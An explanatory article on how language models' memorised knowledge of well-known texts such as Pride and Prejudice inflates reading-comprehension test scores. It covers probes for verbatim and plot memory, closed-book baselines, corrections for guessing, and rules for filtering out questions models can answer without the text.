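# Controlling for memorised knowledge when testing whether a language model answers from a supplied text

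## How a model can answer questions about a text without reading it

Evaluators test whether a language model can read by giving it a text, asking questions about it and counting the right answers. Suppose the text is Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* and the question is whom Charlotte Lucas marries. A model can find the answer, Mr Collins, in the novel. It can also give that answer without the novel in its input, because people have been writing about *Pride and Prejudice* for two centuries and much of that writing is on the web.

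A language model is a program that writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model cannot look up the texts it was trained on; it has only the weights. A user then sends the model a prompt, which contains instructions, a question and, in a reading test, the supplied text, which researchers also call the context. Sometimes a search program chooses that text by finding relevant passages in a collection of documents and adding them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard approach to tasks that need a lot of knowledge, since developers don't have to retrain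 the model.

Memorised knowledge is whatever the model can draw from its weights without the supplied text. Most papers call it parametric knowledge or parametric memory, because the weights are the model's parameters. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a model's ability to retrieve facts without an outside source. For a novel, it includes verbatim memory (the ability to reproduce the exact wording) and plot knowledge (knowing the characters and events without the wording).

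### The routes to a right answer

Reading is the route that the test is meant to measure. The model takes "Mr Collins" from the chapter in which Charlotte accepts him.

A model that has memorised Austen's sentences verbatim could get the name from them without having them in the prompt. *Speak, Memory* (2023) tested this kind of recall with passages from novels, each 40 to 60 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), with a single name blanked out and no other name left in. Filling in the blank requires knowing the book. For a few famous works, a model can recall much more than a name. *Memorization* (2025) reports that a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, after some extra training, reconstructed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* with a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1.

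Plot knowledge is probably the more common route, because it doesn't require remembering the text's wording. Study guides, film reviews and encyclopedia entries all mention Charlotte's marriage. But a model may not remember every answer, even for a famous book. *Realize What Matters* (2026) tested whether the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could count and name the victims in Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, who include nine people aboard the ship *Demeter*. The model failed both from memory and with the whole novel in the prompt. This is only one question and one model, but it suggests why a question that requires details from across a book is harder to answer from a remembered summary than a question about who marries whom.

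The test question itself may have been in the model's training data. If a quiz site in that data carries "Whom does Charlotte Lucas marry?" with the answer underneath, the model can repeat the answer even if it has learned nothing else about the novel. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) searched the web for the questions of 12 multiple-choice tests and found 47% of the questions in one of them, TruthfulQA, online in exact or nearly exact form.

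Finally, the model can guess from the options. If they are Mr Collins, Mrs Bennet, Lady Catherine and Longbourn, a model that knows Austen's heroines marry men can choose Mr Collins because he is the only man. Balepur and colleagues describe a question with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that never sees the question may pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or it may notice that the other things do not degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found both strategies in models' written reasoning. Some models reconstructed the missing question, and some noticed that one option was more specific than the rest. Balepur and colleagues regard reconstruction as less worrying, since the model ends up answering the question that the examiner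 set. In a reading test it is no better, because neither strategy uses the passage.

### Contamination and familiarity

Contamination is the presence of a test's source texts, questions or answers in a model's training data. Familiarity is how much memorised knowledge a model has about a particular text. Neither reliably indicates the other. If a teacher writes twenty new questions on *Pride and Prejudice* and keeps them private, no model will have trained on those questions, but any large model will know the story thoroughly. Conversely, a model may remember almost nothing of an obscure pamphlet that was in its training data.

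Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as contamination. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, flagged more than 90% of the examples in three reading tests as possibly contaminated. In every overlap the researchers inspected by hand, the training data contained the source passage but not the question-answer pairs. They concluded that the model had gained only background information. Balepur and colleagues likewise do not flag a question when web pages contain only the knowledge behind it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this situation derivative contamination and point out that keeping the test questions secret does not prevent it.

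For reading tests, Angulo and colleagues have the stronger argument. The maker of a reading test takes every answer from the source passage, so "background information" about that passage includes the answers. A tester has to measure separately whether the model retained them.

An experiment by Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, gives some idea of how far each kind of exposure can raise a score. They gave a small model further training and then scored it on LIAR2, a test that involves rating the truthfulness of short statements on a six-step scale. Before this training, the model got 14.6% right. Training on news articles and on research papers about fake news, none of which cited the test, raised the score to 22.3%. The score was 26.1% after training on papers about the test, 30.2% after training on the test statements without their labels, and 32.1% after training on the statements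 with their labels. Training on papers about the test, without the test data, therefore produced about two thirds of the largest gain. The model's initial score was below the one-in-six rate expected from random guessing, so part of the improvement may reflect better guessing rather than knowledge.

### Agreement, conflict and silence

Once a model remembers an answer, a supplied text can stand in three relations to it.

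| Case | Supplied text | Example | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Gives the remembered answer | The original chapter, in which Charlotte accepts Mr Collins | "Mr Collins" is right, but text and memory would both produce it |
| Conflict | Contradicts the remembered answer | An edited chapter in which she accepts Mr Wickham | "Mr Wickham" is right and points to the text; "Mr Collins" points to memory |
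| Silent | Does not contain the answer | The opening chapter alone | "Mr Collins" cannot have come from the text; "the text does not say" is right in a test of reading |

Ordinary reading tests consist mostly of agreement cases because their makers collect true passages from encyclopedias, newspapers and books, then ask for true answers. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *RepLiQA*, give the example of TriviaQA, a widely used test whose documents come from Wikipedia and the rest of the web. Models have very likely trained on those pages, so we can't be sure that a good score reflects reading. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, built a small set of pure agreement cases. They chose 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could already answer, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for, and supplied the answer as the context.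 Every model they tried scored at or near 100%, but it was impossible to tell from the scores whether the answers came from the context or from memory.

Agreement cases can be common even in tests designed around search. Liu and colleagues withheld the documents from three standard tests of retrieval-augmented generation. Gemini 2.5 Flash still answered 31% of the questions in one test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% in another. Some of those answers will have been guesses. For the rest, supplying the correct document creates an agreement case.

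### What a system should do in each case

Before marking answers in conflict and silent cases, a tester has to decide what counts as right. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, surveyed earlier work and listed what an ideal system would do. They call a question "known" to a model if the model answers it correctly with no text. Given the original text, the ideal system answers correctly whether or not the question is known, even if irrelevant words are mixed into the text. Given a text that conflicts with memory, it follows the text, because the document may be newer than the training data. Given an irrelevant text or none, it gives the remembered answer if it has one. Otherwise it should reply "unanswerable", though Shaier and colleagues also allow a wrong answer here because many tests force a choice. Its answer should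 be the same with an irrelevant text as with no text.

Basmov and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a system working from a text should decline to answer whenever the text lacks the answer, even if the system remembers one. The two views suit different tasks. Someone who asks a general assistant a question while an unrelated document is open wants the remembered answer, but knowing what contracts usually contain doesn't help someone check whether a particular contract has a notice period. A reading test is like the contract check, so the model should decline when the text lacks the answer. Testers commonly ask for this with a text-only instruction, a prompt that tells the model to use only the supplied text.

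Shaier and colleagues tested 15 systems, most of them small by present standards, and found that they fell well short of the list. On a set of science questions, the language model BERT answered 97.4% of its known questions correctly with the original passage. It gave the new answer only 63.1% of the time when a conflicting answer was swapped into the passage. Irrelevant text also caused problems. When it was present, between 68% and 83% of answers to known questions from the same set stayed the same, depending on the model.

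That instability makes it harder to interpret a model's failure to give a memorised answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* but fails to do so when a passage about medieval poetry precedes the question. The paper cites an earlier study of six models in which the supplied text displaced the learned answer in more than 60% of such cases, whether or not the text was relevant. So a model that fails to say "Mr Collins" when given only the opening chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* may still have memorised whom Charlotte marries.

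Closed-book tests, which put questions to a model without the text, show that models can answer many questions about well-known novels. In their desiderata survey, Shaier and colleagues used only general-knowledge questions. They left out questions about a particular text, such as what a narrator meant by a remark, on the grounds that a model without the text could answer them only by chance. That assumption is reasonable for an unpublished story but not for *Pride and Prejudice*.

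### The problem before large language models

Comprehension tests for human learners have the same problem. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) uses the term "zero comprehension" for questions that a candidate can answer from world knowledge without reading the passage.

The standard reference in machine learning is Kaushik and Lipton (2018), *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* They trained and scored existing models on altered versions of five popular reading tests. Some versions replaced the passage with gibberish that still contained the possible answers, so that only the question was informative. Others kept the passage but paired it with random questions.

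Models answered many questions in the Children's Book Test correctly with either the passage or the question missing. The test shows twenty sentences from a children's book and asks for a word missing from the twenty-first, with ten words to choose from. When the missing word was a name, one model scored 74.9% on the intact test, 50.6% with only the question and 40.8% with only the passage. When it was a verb, another model scored slightly higher without the passage (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). On SQuAD, where the model must mark the answer inside a paragraph, the score fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without the passage and to 14.8 without the question. A test built from CNN news stories was also hard to answer with either part missing. It replaces every name with an anonymous label so that models can't use what they have learned about particular people, and Kaushik and Lipton thought this might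 explain the result.

Those models were small and learned mostly from the test's own training examples, so they exploited clues in the questions and passages themselves. Models trained on much of the web have a different advantage, because they may have already seen the source texts. Two years later, the GPT-3 researchers found SQuAD's source passages in their training data, along with nearly all of the Children's Book Test. A test can therefore pass Kaushik and Lipton's checks and still be full of agreement cases for a later model.

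### Why the source of the answer matters

People who read a test score usually want to know how well a model will answer questions about their own documents, such as a new contract, a patient's file or last week's minutes. The model cannot have memorised those answers, so a score raised by memory overstates how well it will do. Monteiro and colleagues paid writers to invent documents about imaginary people and events, and all 18 models they tested did better on TriviaQA than on the invented documents. Command R+, a model from Cohere, found only half as many of the right answers on the invented documents as on TriviaQA. Familiarity is not the only difference between the two tests, though, and some of the gap may arise because the questions about the invented documents are harder.

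In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and quantities in 100 Wikipedia passages on famous topics with invented ones, but kept the structure of each passage and its questions the same. All nine models were less accurate on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, dropped from 95.67% to 92.30%, which means it made nearly 1.8 times as many errors.

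Inflated scores also make it harder to choose between products. Liu and colleagues found that four retrieval systems scored almost equally well on the standard tests because the model behind them had already memorised many of the answers. When they rebuilt the tests around unfamiliar names, the systems' scores differed clearly.

In the *MemoReason* experiment, on questions that needed some reasoning, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers about the invented passages were true facts from the originals. If a model were simply reciting from memory, its wrong answers should have been those facts. Familiarity seems to help a model work through a passage in some way that Tighidet and colleagues could not identify, so searching the wrong answers for remembered facts will miss most of the effect.

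## Measuring how well a model already knows a story

Familiarity with a story can raise a model's score without showing up in its wrong answers, so a tester has to measure it separately for the particular story and model. The usual method, which researchers call a probe, is to give the model a small piece of the story, or only its title, and check what it can add from memory. Some probes test for verbatim memory and others for knowledge of the plot, and a model may have one without the other.

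### Continuing the text word for word

Extraction is the strictest probe. The tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from a book, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix) and checks whether it continues with the other 50 (the suffix). In the older version, the model picks the most likely token at every step, and the tester counts a success only if all 50 match. This yes-or-no test misses a passage that the model would reproduce on, say, one attempt in seven.

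Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured a probability instead. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A tester can therefore feed in all 100 tokens at once and read off the probability of each true token in the suffix, without having the model write anything. The chance that the model would produce the whole suffix is the product of these 50 numbers:

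p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first suffix token given the prefix, p₂ is the probability of the second given the prefix and the first suffix token, and so on.

A small drop in the probability of each token greatly reduces p. If the model gives each true token a probability of 0.99, p is about 0.61, so the model would write the passage word for word on about three attempts in five. At 0.95 per token, p is about 0.08, and at 0.90 it is about 0.005, or one attempt in 200. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.001, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token. That is very high for ordinary prose, where several different words could come next at most points in a sentence.

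To test a whole book, they moved the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which gives roughly 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated the book's coverage, the share of its text, counted in characters, that falls inside at least one extracted suffix.

They did this for 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. Half were a random sample, and the rest included famous novels, obscure works and books by authors who had sued Meta. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, had a coverage of 96.3% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49.1% for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* and about 12.5% for Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. No model exceeded 0.4%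 for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

Models of similar size also differed on the same book. On *The Alchemist*, DeepSeek V1 67B reached 3.9% and Qwen 2.5 72B reached 5.8%, while Llama reached 49.1%. A model's overall rate is also a poor guide to how well it knows a particular book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. *Memorization* found that extraction rates rise with a book's popularity, but a tester can't safely infer how well a model knows a book from the book's fame or from another model's score.

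A model can also remember some parts of a book much better than others. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain quotations that many websites repeat. Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only four small parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. If a reading test uses one chapter, the tester should therefore measure how well the model remembers that chapter, because the average for the whole book may be very different.

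### Separating memory from good prediction

A model can sometimes continue a text correctly because the next words are easy to predict. Researchers can check for this by running the same probe on writing that the model can't have seen. In the 200-book study, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on novels published in 2025, after the models' training cutoff. For Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no suffix reached a probability of one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. A threshold of one in a thousand is therefore very cautious.

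Shorter matches are much less reliable evidence of memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the model OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after its training cutoff. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and one of the later ones, which was found to contain text from the training data.

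The same researchers compared individual books with newer books by the same authors. They removed quotations from the newer book and used the highest probability that the model gave to any remaining passage as a threshold. Anything in the older book above that threshold counted as memorised. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would produce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts. Its memorisation of the rest was detectable but too weak for it to reproduce the text in that many attempts. This weaker memorisation might still help the model choose between options in a multiple-choice test, though the experiment did not examine that.

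A failed extraction is weak evidence that a model doesn't know a text, because the result depends on the length of the prefix. In the 200-book study, lengthening the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens raised Llama's coverage of *Beloved* from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. Reading tests usually supply much more than 50 tokens, so a model with a whole chapter in its prompt may recall wording that the standard probe would miss.

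### Counting copies that are almost exact

Exact matching can also fail because of punctuation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, give an example from the end of *The Great Gatsby*, where the narrator calls Tom and Daisy careless people. When Llama 1 13B continues the passage with its most likely token at each step, it writes Fitzgerald's words but ends with an ellipsis where the book has a full stop. The older yes-or-no test counts this as a failure. The exact text has a probability of 0.143, which is high, but this figure excludes the probability of slightly different versions.

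To include near-verbatim versions, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) accepts any continuation within five edits of the true suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. There are far too many such continuations to add up all their probabilities, since replacing just two tokens allows more than a trillion versions. The tester could instead have the model write the passage repeatedly and count the near copies, but this can take about 100,000 attempts per passage.

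Their shortcut builds the most likely continuations one token at a time. At each step, it extends each partial continuation with the 40 most likely next tokens and keeps the best 20 results. After 50 steps, it adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the book. The total is a lower bound, because the search may have discarded some near copies. For the passage about Tom and Daisy, the total is 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

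For Llama 2 70B, near-verbatim extraction found 1,606 passages from *The Great Gatsby* that exact matching had missed. Exact matching had given 80.3% of these a probability of zero. This can happen because the measurement counts only the model's 40 likeliest tokens at each step, so a passage gets a probability of zero if even one of its tokens falls outside that list. One typical near copy differed from the book only by a space after a dash. The model may have been trained on several editions, and the tester's copy may follow yet another. Since punctuation rarely affects the answer to a comprehension question, near-verbatim extraction is the better measure for a reading test.

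All these calculations need the probability of every token. Anyone can obtain it for a downloadable model, but the provider of a commercial model may not share it, leaving a tester with only the model's output. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found verbatim memory of books in commercial models too, recovering long passages from some famous books. It counted only passages that followed the book closely and were so long that memory was by far the most likely explanation.

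### Filling in a missing name

OpenAI did not share word probabilities when the researchers behind *Speak, Memory* wanted to find out which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 knew. Their probe, called name cloze, needs only a one-word reply: the model fills in the only name in a short passage, which the tester has blanked out. It works as follows:

1. The tester picks 100 such passages at random from each book.
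2. The tester tells the model that it has seen the passage in training.
3. After two worked examples, the model must reply with a single proper name, and must guess if it is unsure.
4. The book's score is the share of the 100 names that the model gets right.

The researchers applied this test to 571 works of fiction. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would have scored 0.6%. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and got nothing right. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 62% on *Pride and Prejudice*, where ChatGPT scored 13%. GPT-4 averaged 24.4% on a set of novels published before 1923, but only 2.0% on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. Those models are now old, but testers still use the method.

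In their work on matched comparisons, Cooper and colleagues list name cloze among the probes whose matches are too short to separate memory from prediction. That is a fair objection to any single correct name, but a score of 62 out of 100 is much harder to explain by guessing, because the human reader and the "Mary" strategy did so badly. A score of 3% or 4% could easily be guesswork, and the tester would need the score on a comparable unseen book to interpret it.

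Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024), in *Remember to Forget*, repeated the experiment with freely available models. The best of these averaged just under 1%, with most books at or near zero, whereas GPT-4 had averaged 6.81% across all the English books. They also noticed that some passages contain words that identify the book. The *Harry Potter* passages, for example, include words such as "Quidditch" and "Muggles", which stay in the text because they are not names of characters. A model that merely associates those words with the series can answer "Harry" and will often be right.

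One of their *Pride and Prejudice* passages shows another way to get the name right. An anxious character wants to visit another woman, cannot have the carriage, does not ride and decides to walk. Anyone who remembers that Elizabeth Bennet walks to Netherfield to see her sick sister can fill in the blank, even without remembering any of Austen's sentences. Name cloze therefore measures a mixture of verbatim memory and plot knowledge. This is a serious weakness for proving that a model copied a book, but it matters less for preparing a reading test, because either kind of memory could let the model answer without using the supplied text.

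A bigger problem is that a model may guess names it has memorised from other books. *Speak, Memory* found that when GPT-4 and ChatGPT guessed wrongly, they were more likely to give a name from a book they had memorised than from one they had not. A model could therefore score fairly well on an obscure novel it has never seen if the heroine shares a name, such as Alice, with a character in a memorised book. Online excerpts can also produce some memory of a book whose full text is absent from the training data, as Zhang and colleagues found using a model with public training data. A good score on a few famous scenes may therefore be a poor guide to how well the model knows the others.

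Some evidence suggests that name cloze scores predict an advantage on other tasks. In *Speak, Memory*, the GPT models were better at giving a book's year of publication, and at estimating how much time passes in a passage, when they had memorised the book. Giving the year is itself a test of memory, but estimating the time is closer to reading. Zhang and colleagues consider this evidence equivocal.

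### Five probes for one story

A tester needs more than one probe to rule out memory altogether. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models play characters from the middle of a story onwards and compared the result with the author's continuation. The comparison would have been invalid if a model had remembered what the author wrote. They chose 20 English short stories published in magazines in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and tested each story on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

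| Probe | What the model receives | What it has to give | What suggests memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The opening 300 words | The name of the work | The right work |
| Name cloze | A 50-word passage with one character's name hidden | The name | The right name |
| Continuation | A 60-word prefix | The exact next words | Many shared four-word sequences, or a long unbroken match |
| Ending | The title and a synopsis of the setup | The ending | The author's ending |
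| Title | The title, author and place of publication | Whether it knows the story | Knowledge of this particular story |

Zhang and colleagues kept a story only if none of the five probes gave evidence of memory in any of the six models. Several results looked suspicious, so they reviewed each one by hand and concluded that none came from memory. Some character names were simply easy to guess, and they replaced one story in which any model could guess the hidden names. Some continuations matched because drama scripts repeat a similar header at the start of every scene. A few odd results came from faults in the service running the model and disappeared when the team repeated the test.

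Some models also predicted endings correctly because the scripts followed the conventions of their genre. Zhang and colleagues did not count this as memory, and kept the scripts. That was reasonable for their purpose but would not be enough for a reading test. If a model can tell from the setup of a romance that the couple will marry, correctly answering whether they marry doesn't show that it read the last scene. The tester should drop the question even if the model has never seen the script.

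All forty stories were new or unpublished, so these results show what causes false alarms but not how reliably the five probes would detect a story that a model does know. *OWL* (2025) gives some idea of that reliability for two of the probes. It tested whether models could name the book a passage came from when the passage included a character's name, had the name hidden or contained no names. It also ran name cloze. Accuracy was high for well-known titles such as *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men*, but close to zero for less prominent works and for translations that the models had not seen.

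### Choosing a probe for the questions in the test

A model can know a story's plot even if it fails every probe of wording. For example, a model trained on study guides to *Pride and Prejudice* but very little of the novel might fail to continue Austen's sentences, miss most of the hidden names and not recognise a page from the middle, yet still report that Lydia runs away with Wickham. Of the five probes in *ANIMASK*, only the ending and title probes are likely to reveal this kind of knowledge. The title probe is easy to misread because a model may say that it knows a story when it doesn't, so the tester should ask it for an event that the title does not suggest.

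Conversely, a model may recognise a famous opening line, or even recite the first page, but have learned little about what happens in chapter 40. Which result matters depends on the questions in the reading test.

| Question in the reading test | Most useful probe | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| The exact words of a sentence or speech | Extraction, including near copies, on the chapter in the test | A short prefix may miss wording that a longer one brings back |
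| Which character does something in a scene | Name cloze on passages from that scene | Common names, giveaway words and names borrowed from other books |
| How the story ends, or who marries or dies at the end | Ending probe | An ending that anyone could predict from the genre |
| Which book a passage comes from | Recognition | Character names in the passage may reveal the book |

Many comprehension questions fit none of these rows. For example, a test might ask what Lydia buys while she waits for her sisters at the inn (a bonnet). A model could know this without being able to recite the scene, or it could know the whole plot but not this detail. The most direct way to check whether a model knows such a detail is to ask it the test question closed-book.

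## Testing the model with the text left out

In a closed-book test, the tester names the book, leaves out the supplied text and tells the model to answer from its own knowledge. If the model answers that Lydia buys a bonnet, it has either memorised the scene or guessed correctly.

Some testers subtract the closed-book score from the score with the text to estimate how much the text helped. Others delete the questions that models can answer closed-book and score only the rest. In both cases, the other instructions should stay the same with and without the text, since changing them can itself move a score.

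### Allowing for lucky guesses

A closed-book score on a multiple-choice test includes some luck. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among the options for the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its score s is then k + (1 − k) × c. Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

The score corrected for guessing is the raw score minus chance, divided by one minus chance. With four options, chance is 25%, so a closed-book score of 60% suggests that the model can answer about 47% of the questions from memory. Without options, chance is close to zero and the correction changes little.

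Correcting for guessing matters when comparing tests with different formats. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, wrote 779 four-option questions about 61 films, none later than 1963. They gave three models only the title and year of each film. GPT-5.5 answered 38.8% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 40.7%. Bamman and colleagues also cite an earlier film test on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.3% in the same way. Guessing alone would score 50% on the earlier test and 25% on the new one. The correction narrows the gap, giving 33% for the earlier test and 18% to 21% for the new one.

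The formula assumes that a model without the answer picks at random, and real models don't. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 2,305 questions about 89 novels, once with four options and once with none. Without the novels, GPT-4 scored 60.94% with options and 34.30% on free answers. The correction lowers the first figure only to 48%, presumably because GPT-4 could rule out some implausible options or recognise an answer it could not produce unaided. A smaller model, InternLM2-Chat-20B, scored 33.05% with options, which the correction reduces to 11%, yet it got 15.51% of the free answers right. When it didn't know the answer, it seems to have picked a wrong option more often than it would have by chance. Free answers are therefore the better way to estimate what a model remembers, provided the marking accepts different wordings of the same answer.

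Another approach is to make guessing less likely to succeed. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, a test in which each item is a pair of claims about the same event in a novel, one true and one false. The model judges the claims separately and earns credit only if it gets both right. Random guessing scores 25%, and a model that calls everything true scores zero. With a simple prompt, one small model, Gemma-10M, came close to calling everything true. It judged 77.5% of the true claims correctly but only 18.7% of the false ones, and it got 7.5% of the pairs right. Pair scoring does not control for memory, however, since a model that remembers the novel will get both claims right.

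### Why subtraction does not measure reading

On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model answers 60 correctly without the text and 75 correctly with it. It answers 57 correctly both times.

| | Right with the text | Wrong with the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the text | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong without the text | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Subtracting 60 from 75 gives 15, which is the 18 questions the model got right only with the text minus the 3 it got right only without it. The 57 questions it got right both times cancel out. These are agreement cases, so the score can't show whether the model used the text or its memory to answer them.

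Two very different models could produce this table, and subtraction gives 15 for both. One takes all 75 correct answers from the text and would score about 75 on an unfamiliar book. The other takes only 18 from the text and recalls the other 57 from memory. It might score 45 on an unfamiliar book, if it does as well there as on the 40 questions it could not answer from memory, where it got 18 right (45%).

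Subtracting the score without the text from the score with it also makes a model seem worse at using the text the more answers it has memorised. A model that answers all 100 questions correctly with the text gains 40 points if it can answer 60 without it, but only 5 if it can answer 95.

A tester should at least record the result for each question, because the two totals don't show how many questions the model answered correctly both times. If it gets 60 of 100 questions right without the text and 75 with it, that overlap could be anywhere from 35 to 60. With an overlap of 35, the text would have corrected 40 answers and spoiled 25, a strange result that the difference of 15 would conceal.

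NovelQA is an early example of such a baseline on famous novels. With the novels in the prompt, GPT-4 scored about 72% on multiple-choice questions and 47% on free-answer questions, though the closed-book comparison lists these scores as 70% and 48%. Including the text raised the score by between 9 and 14 points in each format. For the reasons above, this does not show that GPT-4 made little use of the novels.

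A second complication was that the novels averaged more than 200,000 tokens and GPT-4 could take in only 128,000, so Wang and colleagues cut off the ends of the longer ones. On questions whose evidence came after the first 100,000 tokens, GPT-4 scored 59.22% with options and 32.01% on free answers, almost the same as its closed-book averages for the whole test. For many of these questions the relevant page was missing, so GPT-4 was in practice answering them closed-book.

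### Deleting the questions that models can answer

Filtering discards the 57 undetermined questions. In the invented example, the tester deletes all 60 questions that the model answered correctly closed-book and scores it on the other 40. Its score falls from 75% to 45%, or to 27% after the correction for guessing.

If the tester deleted questions separately for each model, each model would be tested on a different set. Benchmark makers therefore usually choose a panel of a few models and delete the same questions for every model tested. They then have to decide how many panel models must answer a question correctly without the text before that question is deleted.

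In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the strictest rule. They removed every question that any of four models answered correctly without the book. They collected 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese, and had DeepSeek-R1 write questions from online plot summaries and passages of the books. They first removed questions whose answers a model with web search could not confirm, and questions about things that few web pages mention. Then they had GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro try to answer without the books. Of 11,584 questions, 1,124 passed all the checks, and this closed-book check removed most of the others. On the remaining questions, the best closed-book score was 11.7%, from OpenAI's o1, which was not one of the four models. With the full novel in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6%.

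*RECON* (Arya, 2026) removed a question if two of three models (GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered it correctly without the text. This filter removed 190 of 1,604 questions, or 11.8%. The models could not have remembered the answers, because the questions depend on the details of 24 case files that a program had invented, describing crimes, medical incidents and financial frauds. They must have guessed the answers or inferred them from the wording of the questions and options, even though the prompt told them to abstain if they were unsure. Models will likewise have guessed, not remembered, some of the answers to questions that a filter removes from a test on a real novel. A closed-book score on comparable invented texts is therefore a better estimate of chance than one divided by the number of options.

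For the films, Bamman and colleagues ranked the questions by how many of the three models had answered them correctly from the title and year. They added questions, starting with those that the fewest models had answered correctly, until the average closed-book score reached 25%. This left 628 of the 779 questions. Across the three models, the number of correct answers fell from about 926 to about 471. That is a loss of 455 over 151 deleted questions, or about three per question, so all three models had answered virtually every deleted question correctly. The questions that only one or two models had answered correctly stayed in.

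These rules lead to different errors. The table gives the chance that each rule deletes a four-option question, assuming that a model without the answer guesses at random.

| Rule | If no model knows the answer | If one model knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four models right (Du and colleagues) | 68% | 100% |
| Two of three right (Arya) | 16% | 44% |
| All three right (in effect, Bamman and colleagues) | 2% | 6% |

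On a multiple-choice test, the any-of-four rule would delete two thirds of the questions that no model had memorised. It worked for the novels because those questions have no options, and a model rarely guesses a name or a number correctly. The all-three rule deletes almost no unmemorised questions, but it keeps nearly every question that only one model has memorised. A model can average 25% even when it has memorised some answers, because it may do worse than chance on the others.

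Even the strict rule left in some questions that models could answer from memory. It removed every question that any panel model had answered correctly, so those models should have scored zero on the remaining questions about the novels. With the same closed-book prompt, GPT-4.1 still scored 4.4%, DeepSeek-R1 7.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.4%, probably because a model's answers vary between runs. If a model answers a question correctly on half its attempts, a single test will miss that question half the time. Testing five times and removing the question after any correct answer would miss it about 3% of the time.

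### When the text brings an answer back

Both uses of the closed-book test assume that a model which fails without the text has not memorised the answer. But people often fail to recall a line of a song until they hear the line before it, and something similar may happen in a model. It may fail to answer correctly when asked only what Lydia buys, then produce the answer from memory when the chapter in its prompt cues it. The test would count that question as unknown and attribute the later answer to reading. If this is common, neither the 18 rescued questions in the invented example nor the questions left after filtering measure reading alone.

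Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from another benchmark, which had replaced the main names in well-known novels so that models could not rely on memory. The model recognised the original novels and identified what had changed. A model can therefore recognise a book even when its main names have been changed, though recognising a book is easier than recalling a particular fact from it.

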